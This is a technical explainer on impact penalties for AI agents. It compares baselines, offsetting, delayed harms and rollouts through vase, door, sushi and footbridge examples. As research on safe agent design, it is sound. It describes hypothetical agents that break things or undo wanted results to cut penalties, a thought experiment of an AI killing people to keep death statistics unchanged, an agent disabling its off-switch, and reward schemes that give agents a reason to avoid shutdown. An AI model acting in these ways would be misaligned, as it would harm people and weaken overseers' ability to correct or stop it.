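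In practice, c is often close to zero. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to how people write task rewards. A designer rewards a state that signals completion, such as the vase being off the belt, but usually wants a later consequence, such as having an unbroken vase. Except in simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. The later consequences therefore get zero reward by omission, while the penalty covers them automatically, so the agent loses no reward by reversing what the designer wanted.

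An agent may have reason to undo more than the task's result. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent may have changed a great deal before it began to consider its impact, or because some other incentive outweighed the penalty at the time. An inaction baseline then favours reversing those changes as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal does.

Offsetting is worse for old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose that a robot builds a footbridge and people move to the far side of the river. A year later, the comparison world still has no bridge, so the robot can reduce the difference by taking the bridge down. The term c in the condition includes only the reward the robot would lose, so the harm to the people across the river enters the sum only if the deviation measure happens to register it.

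### Is the baseline or the deviation measure at fault?

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues attributed offsetting to the deviation measure. Distance is symmetric, so an agent gets the same penalty for saving a vase that would have broken as for breaking one that would have survived. They argued that a measure should penalize irreversible effects more than reversible ones, and their experiment seemed to support this. With relative reachability and the same inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt and left it off.

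The two-state example with a whole vase (W) and a broken one (B) shows why. This time the agent has rescued the vase, so the actual state is W and the baseline state is B. The agent can still get from W to B by putting the vase back, but it can't get from B to W. Without discounting, relative reachability is therefore

½ · [ max(R(B, W) − R(W, W), 0) + max(R(B, B) − R(W, B), 0) ] = ½ · [ max(0 − 1, 0) + max(1 − 1, 0) ] = 0

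Moving the vase is reversible, so the agent hasn't lost access to anything it would have had by default. It has gained access to W, but the measure doesn't count gains, so the rescue incurs no penalty that the agent could reduce by offsetting.

This escape depends on two details of the measure. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the first term becomes 1 and the penalty becomes ½. If it discounts reachability, B is slightly less reachable from W than from B itself, because putting the vase back and letting it break takes time. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and three steps to break the vase.

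| Deviation measure, with an inaction baseline | Deviation while the vase is safe | Incentive to put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | 0 | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | 0.5 | Yes |
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.03 | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | 0.015 | Yes |

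The last figure adds up to only about 0.22β over the 15 steps that the agent saves by putting the vase back. But the agent loses nothing by putting it back, so any gain is enough to make it do so.

Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that discounted relative reachability might lead to offsetting under strong discounting and in long episodes. In their 2019 revision, they found the incentive to offset in ordinary Vase episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. They attributed offsetting to the baseline and said that the deviation measure can hide it.

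A designer could avoid the problem by leaving out discounting and counting only losses, but an undiscounted measure does not penalize damage that the agent could eventually repair. If the agent can mend a vase, breaking it incurs no penalty, even if the repair would take a very long time and the agent never starts it. In the 2018 experiments, an early form of Sushi had no goal square, and the agent occasionally knocked the dish off the belt by accident while exploring. It then had no incentive to put the dish back, because being able to do so was enough to avoid a penalty.

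### The Offset test

Turner and colleagues separated the two explanations more directly in *Conservative Agency*. They adapted the vase and belt for a test called Offset, in which the agent earns 1 point for rescuing the vase by moving down twice. Putting the vase back on the belt takes 2 points off the hidden score. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt scores 1, one that does nothing scores 0, and one that offsets the rescue scores −1.

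The table sets the results beside those from the pallet test for interference.

| Penalty | Baseline | Offset | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Fail | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed, so the penalty caused the failures. Both agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back, although one measured gains and losses in attainable utility and the other measured only losses in reachability. Another attainable utility agent counted only losses but used the stepwise baseline, and it passed. Ignoring gains therefore didn't prevent offsetting with an inaction baseline, and wasn't needed to prevent it with a stepwise one.

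The starting-state agent passed because the vase was whole when the episode began, so letting it break would have moved the world away from its starting state. The same preference for the starting state made the agent block the pallet. Switching to an inaction baseline therefore removed the interference but introduced offsetting.

Most of Turner and colleagues' agents, including the two that failed, planned with perfect models, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error. Because the two studies agree, a programming mistake or a quirk of training is an unlikely explanation. But both used essentially the same scenario, a vase on a belt with a one-time reward for removing it, so they don't show how often real tasks have these features. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds,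 partly because they require observable states. For larger systems, the case for expecting offsetting rests mainly on the condition above.

### Curing cancer and killing as many people

An agent can also offset its result with a different change. In Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated wiki article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The AI treats the global death rate as one of the quantities to preserve, so it cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep annual death statistics unchanged.

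This resembles the vase example, but the AI doesn't reverse its own act. The patients stay cured and the AI kills other people, so only the total number of deaths returns to its old value. When the robot puts the vase back, its work is wasted and the owner loses a vase that would have broken anyway. The people the AI kills would have lived if nobody had switched it on, so compensating with a different harm can be much worse than doing nothing.

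The two behaviours also depend on different parts of the penalty. Reversal brings the world back to the baseline, so any sensible deviation measure will show a smaller difference. Compensation works only if the measure lets two separate effects cancel. A measure that tracked each person separately would count the cured patients and the victims as separate changes, so the killings would increase the penalty. Relative reachability doesn't allow this, because it counts gains as zero. Attainable utility allows some cancellation. If the cure makes a goal easier to achieve, the agent can bring that goal's value back down by making it harder in an unrelated way.

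One possible fix is to exempt the consequences of completing the task. The AI would then not be penalized for the fall in the death rate and would have no reason to raise it again. Yudkowsky objects that this exempts too much. Suppose somebody asks an AI to paint all cars pink, and it uses paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. People noticing that their cars are pink is a consequence of the task, and so is the spread of the machines. To exempt only the noticing, the designer needs a way to tell the two apart. If the only way is to ask which consequences people would like, the designer has to specify human values, which penalizing change in general was meant to avoid.

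### Charging each action once

Turner and colleagues' remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty because the vase would otherwise have stayed on. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safely off the belt, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it there. If it puts the vase back, it receives another penalty because the vase would otherwise have stayed off.

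With the same illustrative penalty of 1 for each deviation, the sums for the 20-step episode become:

| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

The agent can't cancel the penalty for rescuing the vase by putting it back on the belt. Inaction rollouts, which look further ahead, could make each penalty larger, but the agent would still receive the penalty for the rescue only when it took the vase off the belt.

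The argument doesn't depend on the numbers or on the vase. With a stepwise baseline, the no-op always has a penalty of zero, because it is compared with itself, and no action has a lower penalty. So whatever the agent has done, it can keep all its future penalties at zero by doing nothing from now on, and undoing its work can't lower them further. With an inaction baseline, doing nothing has zero penalty only as long as the agent hasn't yet made a difference.

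*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that doing nothing incurs no penalty.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for the AI that cured cancer to kill people afterwards. Once the cure is in use, the cured patients are part of the comparison world at every later step, so killing people would be a new deviation with its own penalty. But the baseline can't prevent offsetting within a single action. Suppose the AI could release a treatment that cures cancer but causes as many deaths as it prevents. If the deviation measure counts only total deaths, this treatment has a lower penalty than a harmless cure, even with a stepwise baseline and a perfect forecast. Preventing this requires a deviation measure that doesn't let the deaths cancel the cures.

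The protection against reversal also depends on judging one action at a time. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a whole plan for a period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. The inaction baseline then restarts with each plan, so offsetting can return within the period. An agent that planned all 20 steps of Vase together would face the original choice between 33 and 48, and would put the vase back.

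Krakovna told AXRP that when she wrote about the stepwise baseline in 2019, she concluded that it was clearly better than the inaction baseline. She later changed her mind because the stepwise baseline misses some delayed harms and removes the incentive to undo things even when an agent should, for example by closing a door it has opened.

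## Harms that appear only later

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each action only once, immediately after acting, so it may receive none for a harm that takes a while to appear.

### A vase in mid-air

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is falling in the actual world and still in the agent's hand in the comparison world, but it is intact in both. Suppose it hits the ground three steps later. By then the comparison world also contains the falling vase, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

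How much damage escapes the penalty depends on the deviation measure. A measure based only on whether the vase is whole misses all of it. Relative reachability and attainable utility depend on what the agent can still do, so if the agent can't catch the falling vase, they register the loss as soon as the agent lets go.

These two measures fail when the agent could still prevent the harm but doesn't. Suppose it puts a vase on a slow conveyor belt. It can still take the vase off, so it has lost no abilities and, ignoring discounting, incurs no penalty. It then stands still until the vase falls off the end, and standing still isn't penalized either. Turner and colleagues describe a similar gap for an agent that disables its own off-switch.

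Current software agents can cause the same kind of harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a programming project running. The code runs, but package managers and other services that depend on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system. In another example, deleting old logs looks like tidying up until an auditor needs them.

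### Simulating two futures

Turner and colleagues' remedy is the inaction rollout. After each action, the designer's program does the following:

1. It takes the actual state s and the baseline state s′, which is where the no-op would have led.
2. From each of them, it simulates the agent doing nothing for many steps.
3. It compares the two simulated futures.

If the agent has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the future that starts from s but stays whole in the one that starts from s′. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

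Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step and give later steps less weight. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and let V(s) be how well the agent could do at some goal from s. For relative reachability, V(s) is how easily the agent can reach one particular state. The rollout value of s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + … ]

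The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic world, a program can compute the sum recursively:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The paper prints this recursion with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which doesn't match its own sum. The deviation is then the average over all goals of

f( RV(s′) − RV(s) )

where f(x) is max(x, 0) if the measure counts only losses and |x| if it counts all change.

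Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the only goal is to have it whole, and γ is 0.9. In the future that starts from s, the goal's value is 1 for two steps and 0 from then on, so RV(s) = 0.1 · (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. In the other future, the value is always 1, so RV(s′) = 1. The deviation is 0.81, or γ². In general, a permanent loss that arrives N steps later adds γ^N to the deviation.

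### One later moment or all of them

Turner and colleagues used a simpler comparison. Their agents simulated doing nothing until time step 9 and compared the two futures only at that step. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses any later effect. The table shows the deviation for a permanent loss under each method, with γ at 0.99 and the single comparison nine steps ahead.

| Steps until the loss | Discounted sum | Single comparison |
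|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0 |

With a single comparison at step 9, an agent that can choose between a harm at step 9 and the same harm at step 10 has a strong reason to choose the later one. The discounted sum has no such cutoff, but a harm 500 steps away still adds almost nothing to the penalty. A single comparison also misses temporary effects. If a robot blocks a doorway from step 3 to step 6, everything is back to normal by step 9, while the discounted sum adds 0.03 to the penalty.

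The discounted sum reduces each future to one number per goal before comparing them, so an early gain can hide a later loss. A robot that burns the furniture makes a warm room easier to achieve tonight but harder next week, and the two effects may cancel. For unreachability, Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the futures at each time step and then averaging the results.

Turner and colleagues found that rollout length didn't affect their results as long as the relevant events had time to happen. Their episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so this is weak evidence about longer delays. Looking further ahead isn't always better. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can change which people are eventually born. They conclude that an impact measure should cover only effects that someone could predict.

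### The door

Rollouts can penalize the agent for a delayed harm without giving it any reason to prevent that harm. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a small example in the 2020 paper. An agent must open the front door of its house to go to the store. The wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

The agent therefore has two routes:

- **Leave the door open:** at home → outside, door open, vase whole → outside, door open, vase broken → at the store.
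- **Close the door:** at home → outside, door open, vase whole → outside, door closed, vase whole → at the store.

To work out the penalties, suppose the only goal is for the vase to be whole, and γ is 0.9. If the agent stays at home and does nothing, the vase stays whole, so the rollout value of the first state is 1. Just after the agent opens the door, the vase is still whole but will break on the next step if the agent does nothing, so the rollout value of that state is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. The value is 0 once the vase is broken and 1 once the door is closed.

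With the stepwise baseline, opening the door costs 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on either route, because the rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing afterwards. What happens next depends on the route:

- If the agent leaves the door open, the vase breaks. It would also have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent pays nothing more.
- If the agent closes the door, the actual state has a value of 1, while the baseline state, in which the vase breaks, has a value of 0. The difference RV(s′) − RV(s) is −1. A measure that counts only losses turns this into 0, and one that counts all change turns it into 1.

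Walking on to the store adds nothing in either case. These are the totals, before multiplying by the penalty weight β:

| Penalty | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts, all change | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, rollouts, losses only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stepwise, rollouts, all change | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Inaction from the start | 2 | 0 |

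If the measure counts only losses, closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty, so the agent will leave the door open if closing it takes even slight effort. If the measure counts all change, as attainable utility does in its standard form, the agent is penalized more for saving the vase than it was for endangering it.

Adjusting β doesn't help. If β is high, the agent won't open the door, even though it could go out and close the door behind it. If β is low enough for the trip to be worthwhile, the agent goes out and leaves the door open.

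The inaction baseline gives the right incentive here because it always compares the current state with one in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole. If the vase breaks, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at each of the two remaining steps. If it closes the door in time, it isn't penalized. The penalty depends on the vase's actual state rather than on a forecast made when the door opened, so the agent benefits from preventing the predicted breakage. This works only while the agent is still receiving rewards. If the wind picked up after the agent had reached the store and the episode had ended, the designer would need a rollout from the final state to include the breakage in the penalty.

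*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a version with higher stakes. A car has to drive down a straight road, and once it accelerates, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, so the agent receives the penalty then. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for it and would probably receive one for braking. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light.

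### Jumping without landing

An inaction rollout simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that if the agent jumps, the rollout leaves out anything it would do to land. Many ordinary actions, such as stepping into a road or lifting a full tray, are safe only because of what the agent does next, so inaction rollouts make them look like accidents. Opening the door likewise gets a high penalty because the simulated agent never closes it.

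Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the inaction policy in the rollout with another policy, such as the agent's current one. The agent would still do nothing in the future predicted from the baseline state, but the future predicted from the actual state would include what the agent is really going to do.

In the door example, this seems to solve the problem if the measure counts only losses. If the agent's policy is to close the door, the vase survives in the simulated future, so opening the door carries no penalty, and neither does closing it. If the policy is to leave the door open, opening it carries a penalty of 0.9. The better policy now has the lower penalty. If the measure counts all change, however, closing the door still carries a penalty of 1, which cancels out the reduction.

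Even with losses only, the solution depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Many learning algorithms choose actions by the reward still to come. Once such an agent is outside, it has already incurred any penalty for opening the door, and it incurs no more whether it closes the door or not. If closing takes any effort, it will leave the door open. The rollout would correctly predict this, so the agent would incur a penalty of 0.9 and leave the door open. To benefit from the new rollout, the agent has to commit to a whole plan before it opens the door.

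There is also a case for the pessimistic forecast, because the agent may be switched off or break down halfway through a plan. If a robot removes a prop that holds up a wall, intending to put in a better one, its owner would probably want the penalty to reflect what happens if the robot stops before replacing it. A rollout of the agent's own policy assumes that the agent won't stop partway.

### What the forecasts require

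An inaction rollout needs a model only of what happens in each state when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their 2019 agents a perfect version of this model. In 2020 they let agents learn it from experience instead, assuming that nothing changes in any state where the agent hadn't yet tried doing nothing. They used the learned model for the inaction baseline and got results similar to those with an exact model. With the same assumption in a rollout, though, an agent that had never seen a vase fall would predict that a dropped vase stays in the air.

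Rolling out the agent's own policy takes a complete model, as Vika notes in a comment under the 2020 post, because the program has to predict the result of every action the agent might take. It also makes the penalty circular, since the penalty for opening the door depends on what the agent will do next, which depends on what it has learned, which depends on the penalty. Each time the agent's behaviour changes during training, the penalties for its earlier actions change as well.

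As with the clumsy visitor, chance creates a problem that a better forecast doesn't remove. If a gust of wind moves a curtain just as a robot acts, the baseline state has to include the same gust. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on ordinary transitions can't work out such a state by itself. The model predicts an average over all possible winds, so comparing that average with the actual curtain would penalize the robot for the wind's effect. The paper proposes estimating the effect of the disturbance from the observed outcome and shifting the prediction for the baseline action by the same amount, which is correct to a first approximation.

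Language-model agents have no simulator of the office or website they work in, so researchers use another language model to predict the consequences of an action. In *SafePred*, Chen and colleagues have this model predict the next screen and then describe the likely long-term effect in words. They avoid step-by-step rollouts, which they consider unreliable when web pages change or contain attacks.

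*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such predictions are. Seven models were given recorded runs of agents doing office and household tasks and asked whether a particular upcoming action would break a safety rule. The models did markedly worse on later actions than on the next one, even though the longest forecasts reached only six actions ahead. Because most actions in the recordings were harmless, some models had high overall accuracy but still missed many of the violations. The test covered forecasts of what an agent will do, which a rollout of the agent's own policy requires. Forecasting the results of inaction might be easier.

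Zhao and colleagues also found that checking each action against a forecast and sending risky ones back for revision made agents use about 6.3 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. All four agents followed the safety rules more closely on the office tasks. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for three. Some of the improvement remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so foresight can't explain all of it. These systems check for rule violations and don't subtract an impact penalty, but a penalty with rollouts would depend on the same kind of forecast.

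Designers can also avoid rollouts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* compares scores for an action with scores for a baseline action at the same step, so it covers a delayed harm only if a scoring model predicts it.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

Krakovna's 2020 post argues that the stepwise baseline fails with the door and succeeds with the rescued vase for the same reason. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own earlier action. The stepwise baseline prevents both because it never rewards undoing, while a baseline that does reward it encourages both. The table summarizes the incentives for a deviation measure that counts all change.

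| Baseline | Close the door? | Leave the rescued vase safe? | Leave the sushi alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |

The door and vase cases differ in the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and nobody wants the draught that comes with it, whereas saving the vase is the purpose of the other task. None of the three baselines contains information about the task's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect results that people want to keep.

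The inaction baseline is also harder to use in training. The comparison state depends on how long ago the agent started, while standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Krakovna suggests two ways around this in the post. The designer could pick one comparison state at random from the do-nothing simulation, or make a single comparison at the start between the agent's whole plan and doing nothing. The second option would also commit the agent to closing the door, but it requires the complete model.

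Naiff and Goel see an agent that plans for a limited period at a time as a possible compromise, because it has a reason to undo recent effects but not old ones. They note that an agent that goes out for groceries should close the door. But the penalty doesn't cover harms that appear after the period ends. If the period is an hour, the agent will close the door but can ignore a dripping pipe that takes a month to rot the floor.

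## Telling wanted undoing from unwanted undoing

To handle both the door and the rescued vase correctly, a designer needs a rule for which effects the agent should undo.

### Means and ends

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed that undoing an effect is desirable if the effect was only a means to the task, and undesirable if it was part of the task's objective. Opening the door was a means, and saving the vase was the objective. This criterion applies to individual effects, not whole actions. If a robot opens a door to let the cat in, it should close the door afterwards but leave the cat inside.

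Lindner and colleagues state nearly the same rule in causal terms: undoing is wanted for states that are instrumental to the task and unwanted for consequences of completing it. The two versions differ on by-products. Suppose the robot sets the rescued vase down in a doorway, where somebody will trip over it. The obstruction is a consequence of the rescue, but nobody asked for it. Under Krakovna and colleagues' version, the robot should clear the doorway, while under Lindner and colleagues' version it seems that it should not. The first answer is better, but it requires someone to say which results of the task people wanted, whereas the causal version only requires knowing what caused what.

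Naiff and Goel offer a compromise in which an agent may undo recent changes but not old ones. This doesn't separate wanted from unwanted undoing in the vase example, because the agent puts the vase back only two steps after rescuing it. They accept that the rule would allow some unwanted undoing, and suggest that this may not be too bad over a short period.

### Undoing planned in advance

Alex Turner draws a different distinction, based on when the agent arranges the undoing. In *ex post* offsetting, the agent causes an effect and then acts again to reverse it. In *ex ante* offsetting, it arranges the reversal beforehand. In Turner's example, the agent presses a button, and a device saves the vase and then puts it back. The agent collects the reward without having to act again.

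Either kind can be wanted or unwanted:

| | The effect was a means | The effect was the point |
|---|---|---|
| Undone afterwards | The agent closes the door behind it | The agent carries the vase back to the belt |
| Undone by prior arrangement | The agent fits a spring that closes the door | The agent builds a machine that saves the vase and then returns it |

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for *ex post* offsetting but not for *ex ante* offsetting. Inaction rollouts can even create an incentive to offset *ex ante*. Suppose the deviation is 1 if the vase's final condition differs between the two simulated futures, and 0 otherwise. Rescuing the vase by hand incurs a penalty of 1, because the vase ends up whole in one future and broken in the other. Pressing the button incurs no penalty, because the vase ends up broken in both. With a reward of 50, the agent nets 50 by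 using the machine and 49 by hand, unless building the machine is also penalized.

Turner didn't find a satisfactory way to forbid this. A penalty that judges every part of a plan separately might stop an agent from building a self-driving car to take someone to work, since each of the car's movements would count against the agent. A penalty that allows advance arrangements in general lets the agent arrange all the same undoing in advance. Turner also suggested penalizing any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. This would penalize putting the vase back, but it would also penalize closing the door, which doesn't get the agent any closer to the store.

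### Paying for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues recommend keeping the inaction baseline and letting the task reward protect wanted results. The agent would get a reward in every state where the task is complete, which here means at every step while the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward for taking it off. They argue that a designer can't be expected to list everything an agent shouldn't do, but that saying which effects belong to the task is part of saying what the agent *should* do.

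In the 20-step episode with a single reward of 50, putting the vase back was worth 48 and leaving it safe was worth 33. A variant spreads roughly the same reward over the 17 steps after the rescue, at 3 points per step, and keeps the penalty of 1 for each step on which the vase is safe.

- If the agent leaves the vase safe, it nets 17 · (3 − 1) = 34.
- If it puts the vase back two steps later, it nets 2 · (3 − 1) = 4.
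- If it never touches the vase, it nets 0.

The earlier condition for offsetting shows why this works. With n steps left and k steps needed to undo the result, offsetting pays when (n − k) · β · d > c, where c is the task reward that the agent gives up. If the agent earns w for each step that the task stays done, then undoing it costs c = (n − k) · w. The number of steps cancels, and offsetting pays only when

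β · d > w

The length of the episode no longer matters, and neither does discounting, because it shrinks the payment and the penalty at each step by the same factor. Any penalty weight β below w/d now makes it best to rescue the vase and leave it safe, whereas no positive weight did with a single payment. The size of the payment still matters. Krakovna and colleagues' example uses a payment of 1 per step, and with a penalty of 1 per step all three options would total zero.

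The agent also still has a reason to close the door. It gets no reward for an open door, and closing it takes at most a little effort and avoids the penalty for the broken vase.

Krakovna and colleagues argue for this remedy but do not test it. None of the test worlds in the 2020 paper has a rescued vase that the agent could put back. The sum above also assumes that the deviation stays constant, which is doubtful when people build on the result. A year after a robot builds a footbridge, for example, the actual world may differ from the world without the bridge by a row of houses. If the deviation grows until β · d exceeds w, the agent may have a reason to remove the bridge once people have come to depend on it.

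### What the continuing payment costs

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh other damage. Suppose the agent can grab the vase at step 3 but knock over a lamp, which adds another 1 to the penalty at every later step. It can instead work carefully, leave the lamp standing and get the vase off the belt at step 8.

| Payment per step | Grab the vase, break the lamp | Work carefully |
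|---|---|---|
| w | 17 · (w − 2) | 12 · (w − 1) |
| 3 | 17 | 24 |
| 10 | 136 | 108 |

With a higher reward, the agent loses more points during the five-step delay, and above 4.4 points per step it sacrifices the lamp. The reward therefore has to be between 1 and 4.4. If the rescue carried a penalty of 100 per step instead of 1, the reward would have to be between 100 and 103.4, which is much harder to get right. A designer who knew about the lamp could work this out, but the penalty is supposed to cover damage the designer hasn't thought of.

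Many tasks also have no finished state. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such tasks the agent collects rewards at various times during an episode, as a robot waiter might for each dish it serves. If the waiter were instead rewarded for every moment a dish stays on the table, it would have a reason to stop the guests from eating. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant, but here the task reward causes it.

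Finally, an agent that earns rewards for as long as its result lasts has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example with 3 points per step, an agent shut down after step 10 loses ten rewards of 3 points and avoids ten penalties of 1 point, a net loss of 20 points. With the single reward, only penalties remain after step 10, so a shutdown would leave the agent 10 points better off. Both figures assume that rewards and penalties stop at shutdown.

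The lamp example is a tuning problem that every impact penalty has in some form. The incentive to avoid shutdown is more worrying, because it grows with the time remaining and would be largest for machines meant to run for years. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved and the field needed a new baseline.

### Restarting the comparison at each reward

In the 2020 post, Vika proposes a way to keep the single reward. The simulation of the do-nothing world normally starts at the beginning of the episode. Under this proposal, it restarts from the actual state each time the agent receives a task reward.

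When the agent takes the vase off the belt and gets its 50 points, the comparison world restarts with the vase safe. Leaving the vase alone then incurs no penalty, while putting it back on the belt incurs a penalty of 1 at each of the next 15 steps. If the rescue also incurs a penalty of 1, the agent scores 49 by leaving the vase safe and 34 by putting it back. On the way to the store, the agent receives no reward until it arrives, so the comparison world is still the one in which it stayed at home and the vase is whole. The agent therefore has a reason to close the door.

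The simulation has to keep running after each restart, because a baseline frozen at the last rewarded state would be a new starting-state baseline and would bring back interference. A summary of the post in the *Alignment Newsletter* first described the baseline as that frozen state, and Krakovna corrected this in the comments.

The proposal depends on rewards being rare and coming only for real results. Designers often add small rewards for progress, called shaping rewards, to help an agent learn. If the agent gets a point for leaving the house, the comparison restarts with the door open and the agent loses its reason to close it. If it gets a reward at every step, the comparison restarts at every step, which is the same as using the stepwise inaction baseline.

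After a restart, the comparison world also includes the effects of whatever the agent did beforehand. If it broke a lamp on the way to the vase, the lamp is broken in the new comparison world too. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, so that the agent is penalized for harm that hasn't happened yet. But this brings back part of the problem with the door. Suppose the agent leaves the door open and reaches the store before the wind picks up, with more errands to do afterwards. It is penalized for the predicted breakage when it collects its reward, and after that the breakage is part of the comparison world. Going home to close the door would save the vase but wouldn't reduce the penalty.

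### Drawing one comparison state at random

Restarts make the inaction baseline even harder to use in training, because the program has to track the last reward as well as the time. Krakovna suggests drawing one comparison state at random from the do-nothing simulation, which makes the penalty depend only on the present state.

This doesn't help distinguish the door from the vase. Whichever state the designer draws, the vase in it is either still on the belt or already broken, so the incentive to put it back remains unless the task reward removes it. Drawing one state can also bring back interference. Suppose a person eats the sushi at step 5 of a 20-step episode, so the dish is uneaten in a quarter of the simulated states. With undiscounted relative reachability in the two-state version of this world, the penalty for letting the person eat is β/2 per step if the designer has drawn one of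 those early states and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.125β per step. The penalty for guarding the dish is zero. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, neither choice is penalized.

### Protecting what follows from the goal

Lindner and colleagues outline another approach, for tasks with a distinct goal state. It uses a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one thing to another if the first directly affects the second. The baseline would keep the agent from interfering with whatever the goal causes but leave it free to reverse anything else.

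In the vase world, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase whole", so the agent should leave the vase whole. In the door example, the goal is "agent at the store". The open door helps the agent get there and also causes the draught that breaks the vase, but being at the store causes neither the open door nor the draught. The agent is therefore free to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues refer to the "children" of the goal, which are only its direct effects, but the protection would probably have to cover indirect effects too. If the goal is a footbridge, people crossing the river is a direct effect, and the houses they then build are an indirect one.

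The graph also helps with Yudkowsky's pink cars example. People notice the new colour because the cars are pink. The self-copying paint machines spread because the AI released them, and they would spread even if the paint failed to stick. Only the noticing results from achieving the goal, so the graph distinguishes the two effects without any information about which of them people would like.

But some consequences of a goal are bad. If every car is pink, drivers will have trouble finding their own in a car park, and the graph protects that difficulty along with the colour's other effects. Lindner and colleagues' objection to the continuing reward, that the state reached by completing a task can itself have side effects, therefore also applies to this proposal.

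Lindner and colleagues don't give a formula for the penalty. A designer could try to build a comparison state by taking the goal and its consequences from the stepwise inaction baseline and everything else from the inaction baseline. But the two parts might be inconsistent. The houses on the far bank would come from one world and the empty building site from the other, and it isn't clear what reachability means from a state that could never exist. The designer also needs the causal graph first. For tasks without a distinct goal state, Lindner and colleagues leave the problem open and suggest causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and rewards to the graph, as a possible framework.

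### What came later

No baseline published since then seems to separate the two kinds of undoing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, from 2025, still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which discourages both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, describes the field's baselines using examples that date from 2017 to 2020.

One later penalty, from *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022), does weaken the incentive to offset. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues prove that its total size depends only on the agent's final impact. According to Naiff and Goel, the agent is penalized at each step for any increase in its distance from the baseline and credited for any decrease, so temporary changes cancel out. An agent that closes the door in time therefore gets no net penalty for having opened it. With an inaction baseline and no discounting, an agent that leaves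 the rescued vase safe gets a total penalty of 1 and nets 49, while one that puts it back nets 50. Offsetting now gains the agent 1 point instead of 15, and the gain doesn't grow with the time remaining, but an agent that can put the vase back without losing reward will still do so.

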